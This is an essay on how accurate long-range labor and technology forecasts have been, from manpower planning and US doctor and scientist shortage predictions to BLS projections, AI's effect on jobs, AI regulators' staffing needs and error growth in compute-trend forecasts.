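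Even these scores cover only part of the original forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had made projections for 162 occupations in 1975, but only 76 remained comparable after the census classification changed. Computer export limits had the same problem when officials stopped using MTOPS. The unit of a long-range forecast may be abandoned before the date the forecast covers.

The American figures also help to separate errors in total employment from errors in occupational shares. Overestimating output makes the forecast too high for every occupation, while getting the shares wrong makes it too high for some and too low for others. Total employment is the sum of the nine broad groups, so its percentage error can't be larger than the largest of theirs. The 1975 total was therefore within about 10%, while single occupations were off by as much as 136%. Most of the error for single occupations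 must have come from how the forecasters divided up the workers. The output forecast may still have been wrong, since an overestimate of output and an overestimate of output per worker would cancel out in the total.

The forecast for 1980 had both problems. Almost all of the errors for the nine groups were in the same direction, which suggests the forecast was wrong about overall employment, and the detailed errors were as large as before. The oil crisis of the early 1970s made forecasts in France and West Germany inaccurate because forecasters greatly underestimated how much it would change the structure of both countries' economies.

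Forecasting growth itself was a greater worry in poorer countries. Richard Jolly and Christopher Colclough, who reviewed African manpower plans in 1972, identified the economic growth rate as the most important variable in forecasts of labor demand. A plan that assumes growth of 6% a year when the economy manages 4% will overestimate output by a third after 15 years, even if its worker ratios are correct. The method encouraged such mistakes because it started from growth targets, which governments rarely set low. Jolly and Colclough also thought that planners had concentrated on formal schooling because they could count it, and had paid less attention to training at work and informal education, which were harder to count.

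In 1973, Bashir Ahamad and Mark Blaug published the best-known set of evaluations, covering ten forecasting studies in eight countries: Canada, the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, India, Nigeria and Thailand. Ahamad had himself made the Canadian forecast for 1975, which missed by an average of 12%. According to Hughes, this and earlier evaluations showed that forecasters could not match graduates to jobs as precisely as planners wanted, and that the links between education and occupation were far more complicated than they had assumed.

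Ahamad and Blaug also described what became known as the paradox of manpower planning. Planners need long forecasts because schools and universities take years to change what they produce, but longer forecasts are less accurate. Legislators who want a threshold to last face much the same problem.

Governments kept using the method despite these problems. It was still the dominant approach in 1985, when Youdi and Hinchliffe edited a review of eleven countries' experience for UNESCO. The review covered market economies such as France, West Germany and Britain as well as developing countries, and it included a more basic criticism, that the data behind the forecasts were too limited for fine adjustments. Herman and Irfan's *Manpower Planning in Pakistan* also reported that most of the exercises there had predictive errors and that researchers generally lamented the lack of adequate data.

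### Why the ratios did not stay fixed

When engineers are scarce, their pay rises, and some employers give part of the work to technicians, buy equipment that needs fewer engineers, or promote people without the usual degree. When engineers are plentiful, employers hire them for jobs that technicians used to do. The manpower requirements approach leaves out these responses by setting the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly employers respond to relative pay, at or near zero.

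The size of the error from assuming a fixed mix of workers depends on how easily employers can substitute one kind of worker for another. Hughes defends the method by citing a survey of manufacturing in developing countries, where estimates of the elasticity of substitution ranged from 0 to 2 and averaged 0.95, which Hughes considers low. But at 0.95, a 10% rise in the relative price of one input cuts its use relative to the other by about 9%, while the method assumes no cut. These estimates also mostly concern substitution between machines and labor, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers and technicians. Hughes argues more convincingly that adjustment takes time. Employers throughout the European Community reported skill shortages from 1987 to 1989, which should not have lasted so long if wages quickly balanced supply and demand.

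*Employment Outlooks* (Neugart and Schömann, 2002) gives several reasons for the delay. Unions and employers may renegotiate wages only every year or two, and workers in a declining industry may wait for a recovery that never comes. So the economists who thought markets made forecasts unnecessary were also too confident.

The last step, from occupations to education, had the least support. Robinson Hollister evaluated the Mediterranean project for the OECD in 1967 and considered three possible reasons why countries needed a more educated workforce: growth in the labor force, a shift towards occupations that need more schooling, and an increase in schooling within each occupation. He found that the third seemed to matter most.

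That result could mean that jobs had become more demanding, in which case planners were right to look at what employers required. Or it could mean that more young people had stayed in school for their own reasons, and employers then hired graduates because there were more of them. If so, the supply of graduates was creating the "requirement" that planners believed they were forecasting. Hollister could not tell which explanation was right, and concluded that the result raised "basic doubts" about the method. Dutch forecasters later allowed for the second possibility by letting the supply of educated people affect their forecast of who would fill each occupation.

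### From too few doctors to too many, and back

The United States has repeatedly reversed its forecasts of how many doctors it will need. In 1959 federal advisers warned of a shortage. Congress began to subsidize the expansion of medical schools in 1963, and the number of new graduates roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and 1980.

In 1980 a federal committee, the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee, predicted a surplus of 70,000 doctors in 1990 and 145,000 in 2000. Its expert panels estimated how many people would have each condition, how many of them ought to see a doctor, and how many patients a doctor could treat. From these estimates, the committee calculated that the country would need 498,000 doctors in 2000, and it expected there to be 643,000. It advised medical schools to cut their entering classes by at least 10%. The schools made no such cut overall, but largely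 stopped growing for the next 25 years.

The predicted surplus, though large, was again a difference between two big numbers. It would have disappeared if the requirement had been only 29% higher. Over 20 years, that is an error of 1.3 percentage points a year in the growth of medical care per doctor's working day, or of anything else that affects how many doctors people use.

Forecasters in the 1990s still expected a surplus of doctors, but for a different reason. Health maintenance organizations, insurance plans that tightly controlled the use of specialists, employed fewer doctors per patient than the rest of American medicine. In 1994 the health researcher Jonathan Weiner applied their staffing ratios to the large share of Americans who seemed likely to join such plans, and forecast a surplus of about 165,000 doctors. Parnes had suggested the same technique, telling planners to copy the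 ratios of more modern firms. It failed here because patients and employers turned against the strictest plans in the late 1990s, and the rest of American medicine did not become like them.

By then the forecasts had affected policy. In 1997 Congress capped the number of hospital training posts that Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, would pay for. That year, the Association of American Medical Colleges and other medical organizations declared that the country was close to a serious oversupply of doctors.

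By 2000 there was no obvious surplus of doctors. Supply had grown at least as fast as the 1980 committee expected, but few doctors were out of work and their incomes were still high. In 2002 the physician Richard Cooper and colleagues argued that demand for doctors follows national income, and forecast a shortage of as many as 200,000 by 2020. In a 2005 report, the Council on Graduate Medical Education, a federal advisory body that had warned of a surplus in the 1990s, predicted a shortage of about 85,000 in 2020. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which had warned of too many doctors in 1997, asked for 30% more medical students in 2006.

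The 1980 forecast is almost impossible to score because the committee estimated how much care people needed, and people may have received more than that. Doctors without enough patients can order extra visits and tests, so there could be a surplus of doctors without unemployment among them. The later shortage forecasts are also hard to score, because nurse practitioners and physician assistants have taken over some of the work that forecasters assigned to doctors.

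### The missing 675,000 scientists

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, produced an even more contentious forecast. GAO's *NSF Review* (1992) traces it to 1984, when the White House requested a study of the supply of and demand for scientists and engineers. The NSF policy analyst Peter House and colleagues began work on it in 1985. In April 1987 NSF published their results as a study of the science and engineering "pipeline" and sent it to more than 2,000 people.

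The best-known version predicted a cumulative shortfall of 675,000 scientists and engineers over about two decades. House's team calculated this figure without forecasting demand from employers, but most people took it to mean that employers would be unable to fill 675,000 jobs. The team took the average number of bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering awarded each year in the mid-1980s, projected how far each later year would fall below it, and added up the differences over more than 20 years. The number of Americans aged 22 was about to drop by roughly a quarter, so there would be fewer degrees if the same share of them studied science. One version of the calculation came to 692,000 degrees between 1985 and 2010, which is only about 27,000 a year.

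The team therefore assumed that the country would need as many new science graduates every year as it had produced in the mid-1980s. This was cruder than the approach of Parnes, who at least tried to connect the number of workers to output. The team also treated students' interest in science as roughly constant, although better pay and prospects could raise it.

The size of the predicted shortage changed as people repeated it. Documents in the *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* give figures from 560,000 to 750,000. In *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage of Scientists*, Richard Atkinson, then president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, relied on an NSF prediction that demand would exceed supply by almost 400,000 in 2000, and thought even this might be conservative. He used the forecast to call for 3,000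 new four-year fellowships for doctoral students.

*Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) reported in October 1991 that a congressional subcommittee was investigating the prediction. Its chairman, Howard Wolpe, wanted to know whether NSF had reviewed the study properly and whether political considerations had influenced it. According to Mervis, a panel that had heard House present the work criticized its methods.

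At the subcommittee's hearing on 8 April 1992, expert witnesses called the study "seriously flawed" and misleading, as West (1994) reported in *Education Week*. The projected shortage should have begun in the late 1980s, but the witnesses said it had never materialized and many fields had a surplus of trained people. The hearing record appeared as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Projecting science and engineering personnel requirements for the 1990s: how good are the numbers?* (1993).

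GAO told the subcommittee that several levels of NSF officials had approved the study and followed the agency's existing procedures for internal review. That is more worrying than a breach of the rules would have been, because it shows that a forecast can pass review without being any good.

NSF and the universities had an interest in predicting a shortage of scientists, since a shortage is a reason to spend more on educating them. Interest alone doesn't make a forecast wrong, and the number of 22-year-olds did fall. But organizations with an interest can choose which forecasts to publicize, and few people who repeat a convenient number will check it. The computer industry's forecast for Itanium servers and the claim that the internet used 8% of American electricity spread in similar ways.

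According to the interagency *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, NSF's education directorate later decided which fields should receive traineeship money without using formal projections. Instead, it asked NSF's scientific directorates where targeted funds could make a difference.

### Training delays and the cobweb

Scientists and doctors take years to train, and the delay can turn a shortage into a surplus even if nobody makes a forecast. In the mid-1970s the labor economist Richard Freeman used a cobweb model to describe this pattern in the job markets for engineers, lawyers and physicists.

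Suppose students choose engineering according to today's salary and graduate four years later. The number of new engineers in year *t* is then

*a* + *b* × *w*(*t* − 4)

where *w* is the salary. Employers hire fewer engineers when the salary is higher, so the number they want is

*c* − *d* × *w*(*t*)

The letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants. If the salary settles at the level where employers hire every new graduate, and *w** is the salary at which the market would be stable, then

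*w*(*t*) − *w** = −(*b*/*d*) × [*w*(*t* − 4) − *w**]

The minus sign makes salaries alternate above and below their stable level. If *b*/*d* is 0.8 and salaries are 10% above the stable level this year, many students choose engineering, and salaries are 8% below the stable level four years later. Enrollment then falls, and four years after that salaries are 6.4% above the stable level. The swings shrink if *b*/*d* is less than one and grow if it is more than one.

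A forecaster who sees high salaries and assumes the shortage will last four more years gets both the direction and the size of the imbalance wrong. Something similar happened in American engineering in the 1970s, when aerospace layoffs discouraged students and the small classes that followed graduated into a much better job market.

Economists still disagree about how much of the cycle comes from students' mistakes. In Freeman's model, students look only at current conditions. Aloysius Siow and Gary Zarkin modeled students who sensibly use everything they know about the future. Neugart and Schömann found no agreement on which kind of model best explains the data, and note that the cycles continue in either kind only if there are large, repeated shocks. That fits the arithmetic above, where a single shock loses about two-thirds of its force after five swings.

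The cobweb model is also an argument for publishing forecasts. Students may rely on current salaries because getting better information takes time and money. If a public agency supplied forecasts for free, more students would use them and the swings might shrink.

Students who believe a forecast also change the outcome. Suppose an agency correctly calculates that, at present enrollments, the country will be short of 10,000 engineers. If 15,000 extra students respond by training as engineers, there will be 5,000 too many. The agency will appear to have been wrong, although it was right about what would have happened if it hadn't published the forecast. Even if exactly 10,000 respond, the forecast will look wrong because it helped prevent the shortage it predicted.

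This feedback makes such forecasts hard to evaluate as well as to make. Hollister had the same problem with the Mediterranean project because nobody knew what enrollments would have been without the plans. AI thresholds can have a similar effect. Kumar and Manning warned that strict rules might discourage some developers from releasing models.

### The case for projections that do not predict

Forecasters changed what they promised after the failures of the 1960s and 1970s. The French planning agency omitted comparisons of supply and demand by occupation from its plan for 1976 to 1980, and omitted occupational projections altogether from the next one. Elsewhere, forecasters shortened their horizons and offered their results as guidance for students, employers and officials.

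British forecasters at the University of Warwick modeled the supply of qualified people and the demand for them separately, with nothing to bring the two into balance. They argued that the resulting gap showed where wages, employers or the government would have to adjust. It was not a prediction, because the gap would close if they did adjust. Wilson (2001), in *Forecasting skill requirements at national and company levels*, adds that labor market forecasting is unavoidable, because anyone who makes a decision about training assumes something about the future. A government can only choose whether to state its assumptions openly.

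Wilson is right about that, and the same is true of legislators who set a compute threshold. But if forecasters treat a gap that opens as a successful warning and a gap that closes as a successful adjustment, no outcome can count against their forecasts. Users then need other evidence that the projections are better than a guess, and there is a little. According to Hughes, a preliminary evaluation of Dutch projections for 1985 to 1992 called their qualitative assessments of job prospects "strikingly accurate". However, the period had not yet ended, there were no quantitative results, and the evaluator worked at the center that had made the projections.

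Neugart and Schömann recommend limiting forecasts to broad groups of occupations and warn against using them as point predictions. Such forecasts can help a student, who may only need to know that prospects for engineers look good. They are less useful to a ministry that must decide how many places to fund, or to a legislature that must write a number into a law.

How far ahead it is worth forecasting also depends on how long training takes. The Brazilian economist Claudio de Moura Castro saw no reason to guess the demand for plumbers or welders ten years ahead, because a country can train them quickly once it needs them. Training a nuclear engineer takes about ten years, so a country that waits for salaries to rise before it starts will be short of nuclear engineers for a long time. The long training time is a good reason to plan ahead, but it doesn't make a ten-year forecast more accurate.

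### Where short forecasts worked

The American armed forces had an easier forecasting problem, at least for the next year or two. *The Accuracy of Simple Enlisted Force Forecasts* (Grissmer, 1985), a RAND Corporation study, tested simple, widely used methods on enlisted personnel (members who are not officers). The tests covered all four services from 1971 to 1980, with forecasts one, three and five years ahead. The short-term forecasts were reasonably accurate for both the size and structure of the force, but the long-term forecasts had very large errors for certain groups.

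The short forecasts benefited from an almost closed system. A hospital that needs a nurse with eight years' experience can hire one from another hospital, but the army can rarely hire a sergeant that way. Nearly everyone enters at the bottom, and the services know exactly how many people they have in each year of service. The main calculation is therefore

people with *k* + 1 years of service next year = people with *k* years now × share who stay

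A small error in the expected retention rate produces a larger forecast error each year. If a planner expects 90% of a group of 10,000 to stay each year and 85% do, the forecast after one year is 9,000 and the actual number is 8,500, an error of 6%. After five years, the forecast is about 5,900 and the actual number is about 4,440, an error of 33%. The retention rate can also change suddenly, because many people decide whether to leave when their first contract ends, and their choice depends on military pay and civilian jobs. The period Grissmer studied included the end of the draft in 1973, which changed who joined and why.

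A five-year forecast also has to cover newcomers. Everyone with less than five years of service on the target date will have enlisted after the planner made the forecast, so the system is not closed for them.

Grissmer found that the errors followed a distinct pattern by year of service, and the pattern was much the same in all four military services. Planners could therefore learn which groups' long-range forecasts to distrust and build better models for those groups first.

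## Can AI's effect on jobs, or the staff that oversight needs, be forecast?

Forecasters can usually tell which broad groups of jobs will grow, but they have been poor at predicting how much a particular job will change. The best record of this comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which still publishes ten-year projections based on a version of the manpower requirements approach. The staff that AI regulators need is harder to forecast, because nobody knows how many models they will oversee or how much work each will take.

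### Ten-year projections of American jobs

The Bureau still uses each industry's output to estimate how many workers it will need, then divides those workers among occupations, as Atalay explains in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (2020). But it starts from projected demand instead of a government target, and it adjusts each occupation's share of an industry's workers for changes it expects.

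The Bureau of Labor Statistics compares its old projections with what happened and with a naive model. For occupations, the naive model assumes that each keeps its share of all jobs. The table combines results for 2014 to 2024 from the Bureau's *Industry Projections Evaluation* and *Occupational Projections Evaluation*.

| Error in the projection for 2024 | Bureau | Naive model |
|---|---|---|
| Total wage and salary jobs outside farming | 6.0% | 13.0% |
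| Share of jobs placed in the wrong one of 22 broad groups | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Share of jobs placed in the wrong detailed occupation | 9.8% | 10.6% |

The last two rows show half the totals that the Bureau reports, because those totals count each misplaced job twice. The Bureau adds up the errors in every group's share, so it counts the job once in the group where it is missing and once in the group where it is extra.

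The Bureau did much better than the naive model on total jobs but only about 7% better on detailed occupations. It correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86% of the time. It was much less accurate about the size of the change, projecting average growth of 6.5% when the actual average was 12.9%. Baker attributes part of the extra job growth to immigration. Errors for industry sectors ranged from 0.1% in wholesale trade to 57.7% in mining.

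Errors in size were often larger for jobs exposed to new technology. A 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics article looked at 27 occupations that writers on automation had called vulnerable.

| Occupation, 2008–18 | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
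| All the listed occupations together | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The total was almost exactly right because large errors in both directions cancelled out. The projections had the right direction for all four occupations in the table, but a later one for telemarketers did not. Two years later, according to Atalay, the Bureau projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7% over the next decade, but the number fell by almost half. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the Bureau has historically underestimated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, the Bureau projected 23% growth for data scientists, but their number grew by 553%.

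The Bureau of Labor Statistics' newest *Employment Projections* (2026) covers 2025 to 2035 and projects that total employment will grow 3.5%, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade. It projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 4.0%, or about 752,000, partly because of AI, while computer and mathematical jobs will grow by 7.3%. These changes are modest because the Bureau assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past, and departs from past trends only where the evidence is convincing (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*). The Bureau acknowledges that AI may progress faster than that, and it does not intend the numbers as a forecast.

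The edition is therefore a useful baseline, but it can't show how far AI might shift employment from past trends. There are already signs that employment can change faster than such projections suggest. The Daily Herald reports that the number of customer service representatives fell by about 130,000, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. The Bureau's 2019–29 edition had projected a loss of 59,000 over the whole decade, though the two figures come from different data series.

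Alongside the new projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted occupations into four categories of exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that the categories are not forecasts of job losses. Three of the five sources behind the categories cover only what AI could do by mid-2023.

### What "47% of jobs" meant

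Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerization, meaning a probability above 0.7. People often miscite this as a prediction that AI will eliminate 47% of American jobs. Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, with advice from machine-learning experts. They then fitted a statistical model relating those labels to nine features of a job, such as originality, negotiation and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate each of 702 occupations' probability of computerization.

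Frey and Osborne described these jobs as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many employers would automate, which would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance. They counted only jobs that existed in 2010 and ignored new ones. The 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics article nevertheless described their figure as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47% in 20 years.

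Their statistical model did well in testing, but the tests measured how closely it reproduced their own labels, not whether those labels were right. Researchers can now check at least the ranking of occupations against actual job growth. Atalay found that occupations with a higher risk score grew more slowly from 2010 to 2019. The score accounted for 18.5% of the variation in growth between occupations, compared with 25.6% for the Bureau's projections and about a third for the two together, so it contained some information that the projections lacked. But it was also closely correlated with an older measure of how routine each job is, so much of its success may not come from any insight into AI.

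A later test, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), is less favorable. It compared risk scores with employment from 2019 to 2024 for 70 occupations. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better. The averages weight all occupations equally, regardless of size, so 131% growth in one small high-risk occupation, fashion and other models, raised the high-risk average from about −6% to −3%. The sample is also unusual because it includes only occupations for which a chatbot seemed either especially useful or especially useless.

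### Hinton's radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has since grown by about 10% and that they earned an average of $571,000 in 2025.

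Gans, an economist who was in the room when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training. Hinton has since said the prediction was only about image analysis. It was partly right about that. Knowable Magazine reports that some AI systems match or beat radiologists at reading certain images, and Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* counts more than 700 radiology models cleared for use in the US.

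The advice was bad because radiologists' employment depends on much more than image analysis. They also consult other doctors and carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Demand also grew. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they could not have corrected the mistake quickly, because a radiology residency often takes five or six years. They expanded training instead, and there is still a shortage. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, training positions rose 33% between 2010 and 2025, but the number of radiologists per 100,000 people hardly changed.

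### What employment data show so far

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest American payroll company and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Experienced workers' employment was stable. The effect remained without technology companies, or without jobs that people can do remotely.

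The gap has since widened, according to Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień. Wystarczy, że nie będzie pracy*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. Most of the difference came from reduced hiring, and the researchers could not establish how much of it AI had caused.

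Studies using other data disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with either earlier summers or older graduates. In Germany, the ifo Institute found 14% fewer 20- to 24-year-olds working full-time in occupations highly exposed to AI than in 2022, as Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports. But Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states. The share of newly hired young people who went into occupations with high AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025.

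Some of these results are compatible, because companies can hire fewer beginners without an immediate rise in graduate unemployment if the graduates take other jobs. Similarly, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment at companies that used AI heavily was no different from that at other companies. For now, the evidence is much stronger for a possible effect on entry-level hiring than for a general loss of jobs.

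### Can job losses trigger support or taxes?

Some current proposals would wait for measured job losses instead of relying on a forecast. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested a trigger that would expand benefits automatically when measures of displacement pass preset levels. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (2025) grouped policies by how severe the disruption turns out to be, and kept taxes on computing or AI output for cases worse than the mildest. That approach needs at least some agreed way to tell how severe the disruption is.

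The unemployment rate is the quickest measure because it is published monthly. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government should send people money when the rate's three-month average rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The rule is designed to detect recessions, and it wrongly signalled one in summer 2024. It could also miss a gradual loss of jobs to AI. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year, the rule would never trigger payments, even though the rate would be two points higher after five years.

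Governments could instead ask employers to report AI-related layoffs. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to do so every quarter. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its mass-layoff form whether automation was a reason, but in the first months none of several hundred said yes. Layoffs may also be the wrong thing to count. In France, contract terminations have fallen along with hiring, so a trigger based on layoffs would have indicated an improvement.

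Household surveys don't show whether AI caused a job loss either. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that the US survey of displaced workers doesn't ask whether AI was responsible. Goldman Sachs therefore scored workers by their occupation's exposure, their industry's use of AI and whether the employer had eliminated the position, and classified the top 30% as probably displaced by AI. This method is reasonable for studying how long such people search for work, but it can't show how many people AI has displaced, because the bank chose the percentage itself.

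The most promising indicator is the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, because a recession affects both. If support for young workers started when the gap reached 10%, it would have started in the United States by November 2025, based on the payroll data. But recessions and booms don't affect all occupations equally. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate in Canadian jobs with a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9% between 2022 and 2026. The rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Across the Canadian economy, youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in jobs where AI could replace people.

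So the gap can appear within months of a change in hiring, but economists may need years to agree on its cause. That delay matters less for unemployment support, because people who can't find work need an income whatever the reason. It matters much more for a tax meant to make AI companies pay for the jobs they eliminate.

### How many people oversight needs

The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up its AI Office in 2024, and the office had more than 125 by 2025. That total includes people who work on research funding, robotics and innovation policy, and only some of the staff review the most capable models.

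The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models and does research but isn't a regulator, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The government gave the institute's predecessor £100 million in 2023. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the center's predecessor in 2024, enough for about 40 people at an assumed $250,000 each. BIS, which must handle licenses under the new rule on remote access to chips, had fewer than 600 people in 2024 for all American export controls.

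Judging whether such staffing numbers are adequate requires an estimate of the work. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Regulators have had little time to find out how long a full review takes, so this estimate assumes that each model needs two to six staff-years of attention a year, where a staff-year is one person's work for a year.

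| Models covered | Two staff-years each | Six staff-years each |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 206 | 618 |
| 306 | 612 | 1,836 |

The highest figure is almost nine times the lowest because the estimates for models and for work each vary about threefold, and the two are multiplied together. Both are unlikely to turn out at the same extreme. If two to six is also a 90% interval and the two errors are independent, the 90% interval for staff is about 280 to 1,330, still nearly a fivefold range. Even the lowest figure, 206, is well above the AI Office's entire headcount in 2025.

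The staffing estimate also depends on what the law requires officials to do. The table includes staff time for every model every year, including old ones. If officials review each model only once, only new models add work. The median forecast for 2028 is 48 new models, which would take 96 to 288 staff-years. A rule that lets one team assess all of a company's models together would reduce the work further. The legislature can decide both matters, and together its choices could change the staffing estimate as much as the forecast number of models does.

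Regulators also have to find staff, and they will be competing with other employers for many of the same people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that American employment will grow 34.6% for data scientists and 21.8% for computer research scientists by 2035. The Bureau's last ten-year projection for these occupations was far too low.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

A forecast of the demand for outside auditors has a much shorter horizon. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The number of companies is known, so the only large uncertainty is the size of each audit. If an audit takes 5 to 20 people, the six companies need 30 to 120, which is a fourfold range even with less than a month to go.

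The range may narrow after 31 January 2027, when minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due. But the companies have to hire their auditors a month earlier, without knowing exactly what the auditors will have to check. They will probably recruit from the same small group of specialists that governments want, and can usually pay more. An auditor that gets much of its income from one of six clients may also find it hard to criticize that client.

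### Will AI do the regulators' work?

AI tools could reduce the staff needed for each model. They can already write and run tests, search long safety reports for inconsistencies and draft summaries. If tools make a share *a* of the work *s* times faster, the remaining work is

(1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*

If half of a review becomes ten times faster, the whole review takes 55% as much staff time as before. The figure cannot fall below 50%, however fast that half becomes, because people still do the other half at the old speed.

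The number of models may grow enough to cancel the saving. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 77 at the end of 2026 to 165 at the end of 2028. If each model took 55% as much work to review, an office that reviews all of them every year would need about 18% more staff in 2028 than in 2026. If the tools could speed up 80% of the work tenfold, the office would need about 40% fewer staff than in 2026.

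Radiology is a reason not to count on the larger saving. Faster image reading did not reduce the need for radiologists, partly because a doctor still had to sign off on each scan and there were more scans to read. Similarly, an official will probably have to take responsibility for a decision to restrict a model, and cheaper testing may lead regulators to demand more tests. The official would also have to check the tools' findings, particularly if the company under review had built the tools.

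If the European Commission records how many hours each review takes, with and without AI tools, it can measure this effect and replace the assumed two to six staff-years with an observed figure before most of the models in the 2028 forecast exist.

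## What makes a long-range forecast good enough to set a threshold?

A forecast is good enough to set a threshold if its likely errors would not change the decision. To judge that, a regulator needs to know how far off the forecast could be by the date that matters, and the consequences of an error in each direction. For a quantity with a trend, such as training compute, a forecaster can estimate the likely error from the trend's history. A reasonable estimate of the error in a five-year forecast of training compute is a factor of 13 in either direction, which is acceptable for some rules and far too wide for others.

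### How error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat a technology trend as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the quantity changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + drift + shock

The shocks are permanent. After a bad year, growth continues from the lower level and does not return to the old line.

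Nobody knows the true drift, so the forecaster takes the average change over the past *m* years and extends it for *t* years. The forecast then goes wrong partly because new shocks accumulate. If the yearly shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of *s*, their variances add up to *s*²*t*. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it includes the average of *m* past shocks, which has a variance of *s*²/*m*. Extending the trend for *t* years multiplies that mistake by *t*, which contributes *s*²*t*²/*m*. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

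error variance ≈ *s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The average change over *m* years depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out. This explains why forecasts that started from AlphaGo Zero differed so much from those that started elsewhere.

Suppose *s* is 0.25 orders of magnitude, so that growth is within a factor of 1.8 of its average in about two years out of three, and the forecaster has ten years of data. The variance five years ahead is 0.0625 × 7.5, or 0.47, and the standard deviation is 0.68 orders of magnitude. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is 1.13 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 13.

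| Horizon | 90% interval, independent shocks | 90% interval, shocks that partly carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 times either way | 2.7 times |
| 2 years | 4.3 times | 5.8 times |
| 5 years | 13 times | 29 times |
| 10 years | 70 times | 280 times |

If the largest training run is growing fivefold a year, the central forecast for five years ahead is 3,125 times today's compute, and the 90% interval runs from about 230 to 42,000 times. Each end of that interval is a factor of about 13 from the central forecast. The error looks smaller when expressed as time, since a factor of 13 is about 19 months of growth and a factor of 70 is about 32 months.

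An *s* of 0.25 may be optimistic for training compute. The record training runs of 2012, 2016, 2020, 2023 and 2025 imply an *s* of roughly 0.5, though only about 0.2 if the series starts in 2016. With an *s* of 0.5, the five-year factor would be 180.

### How the formula did on real technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their model on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, acrylic fiber and Japanese beer. For each possible date in the past, they calculated the drift from the preceding five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

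The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be with independent shocks, because a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond adjusted for this with one setting for all the technologies, and the predicted errors then matched the actual ones at nearly every horizon. The last column of the table uses their setting.

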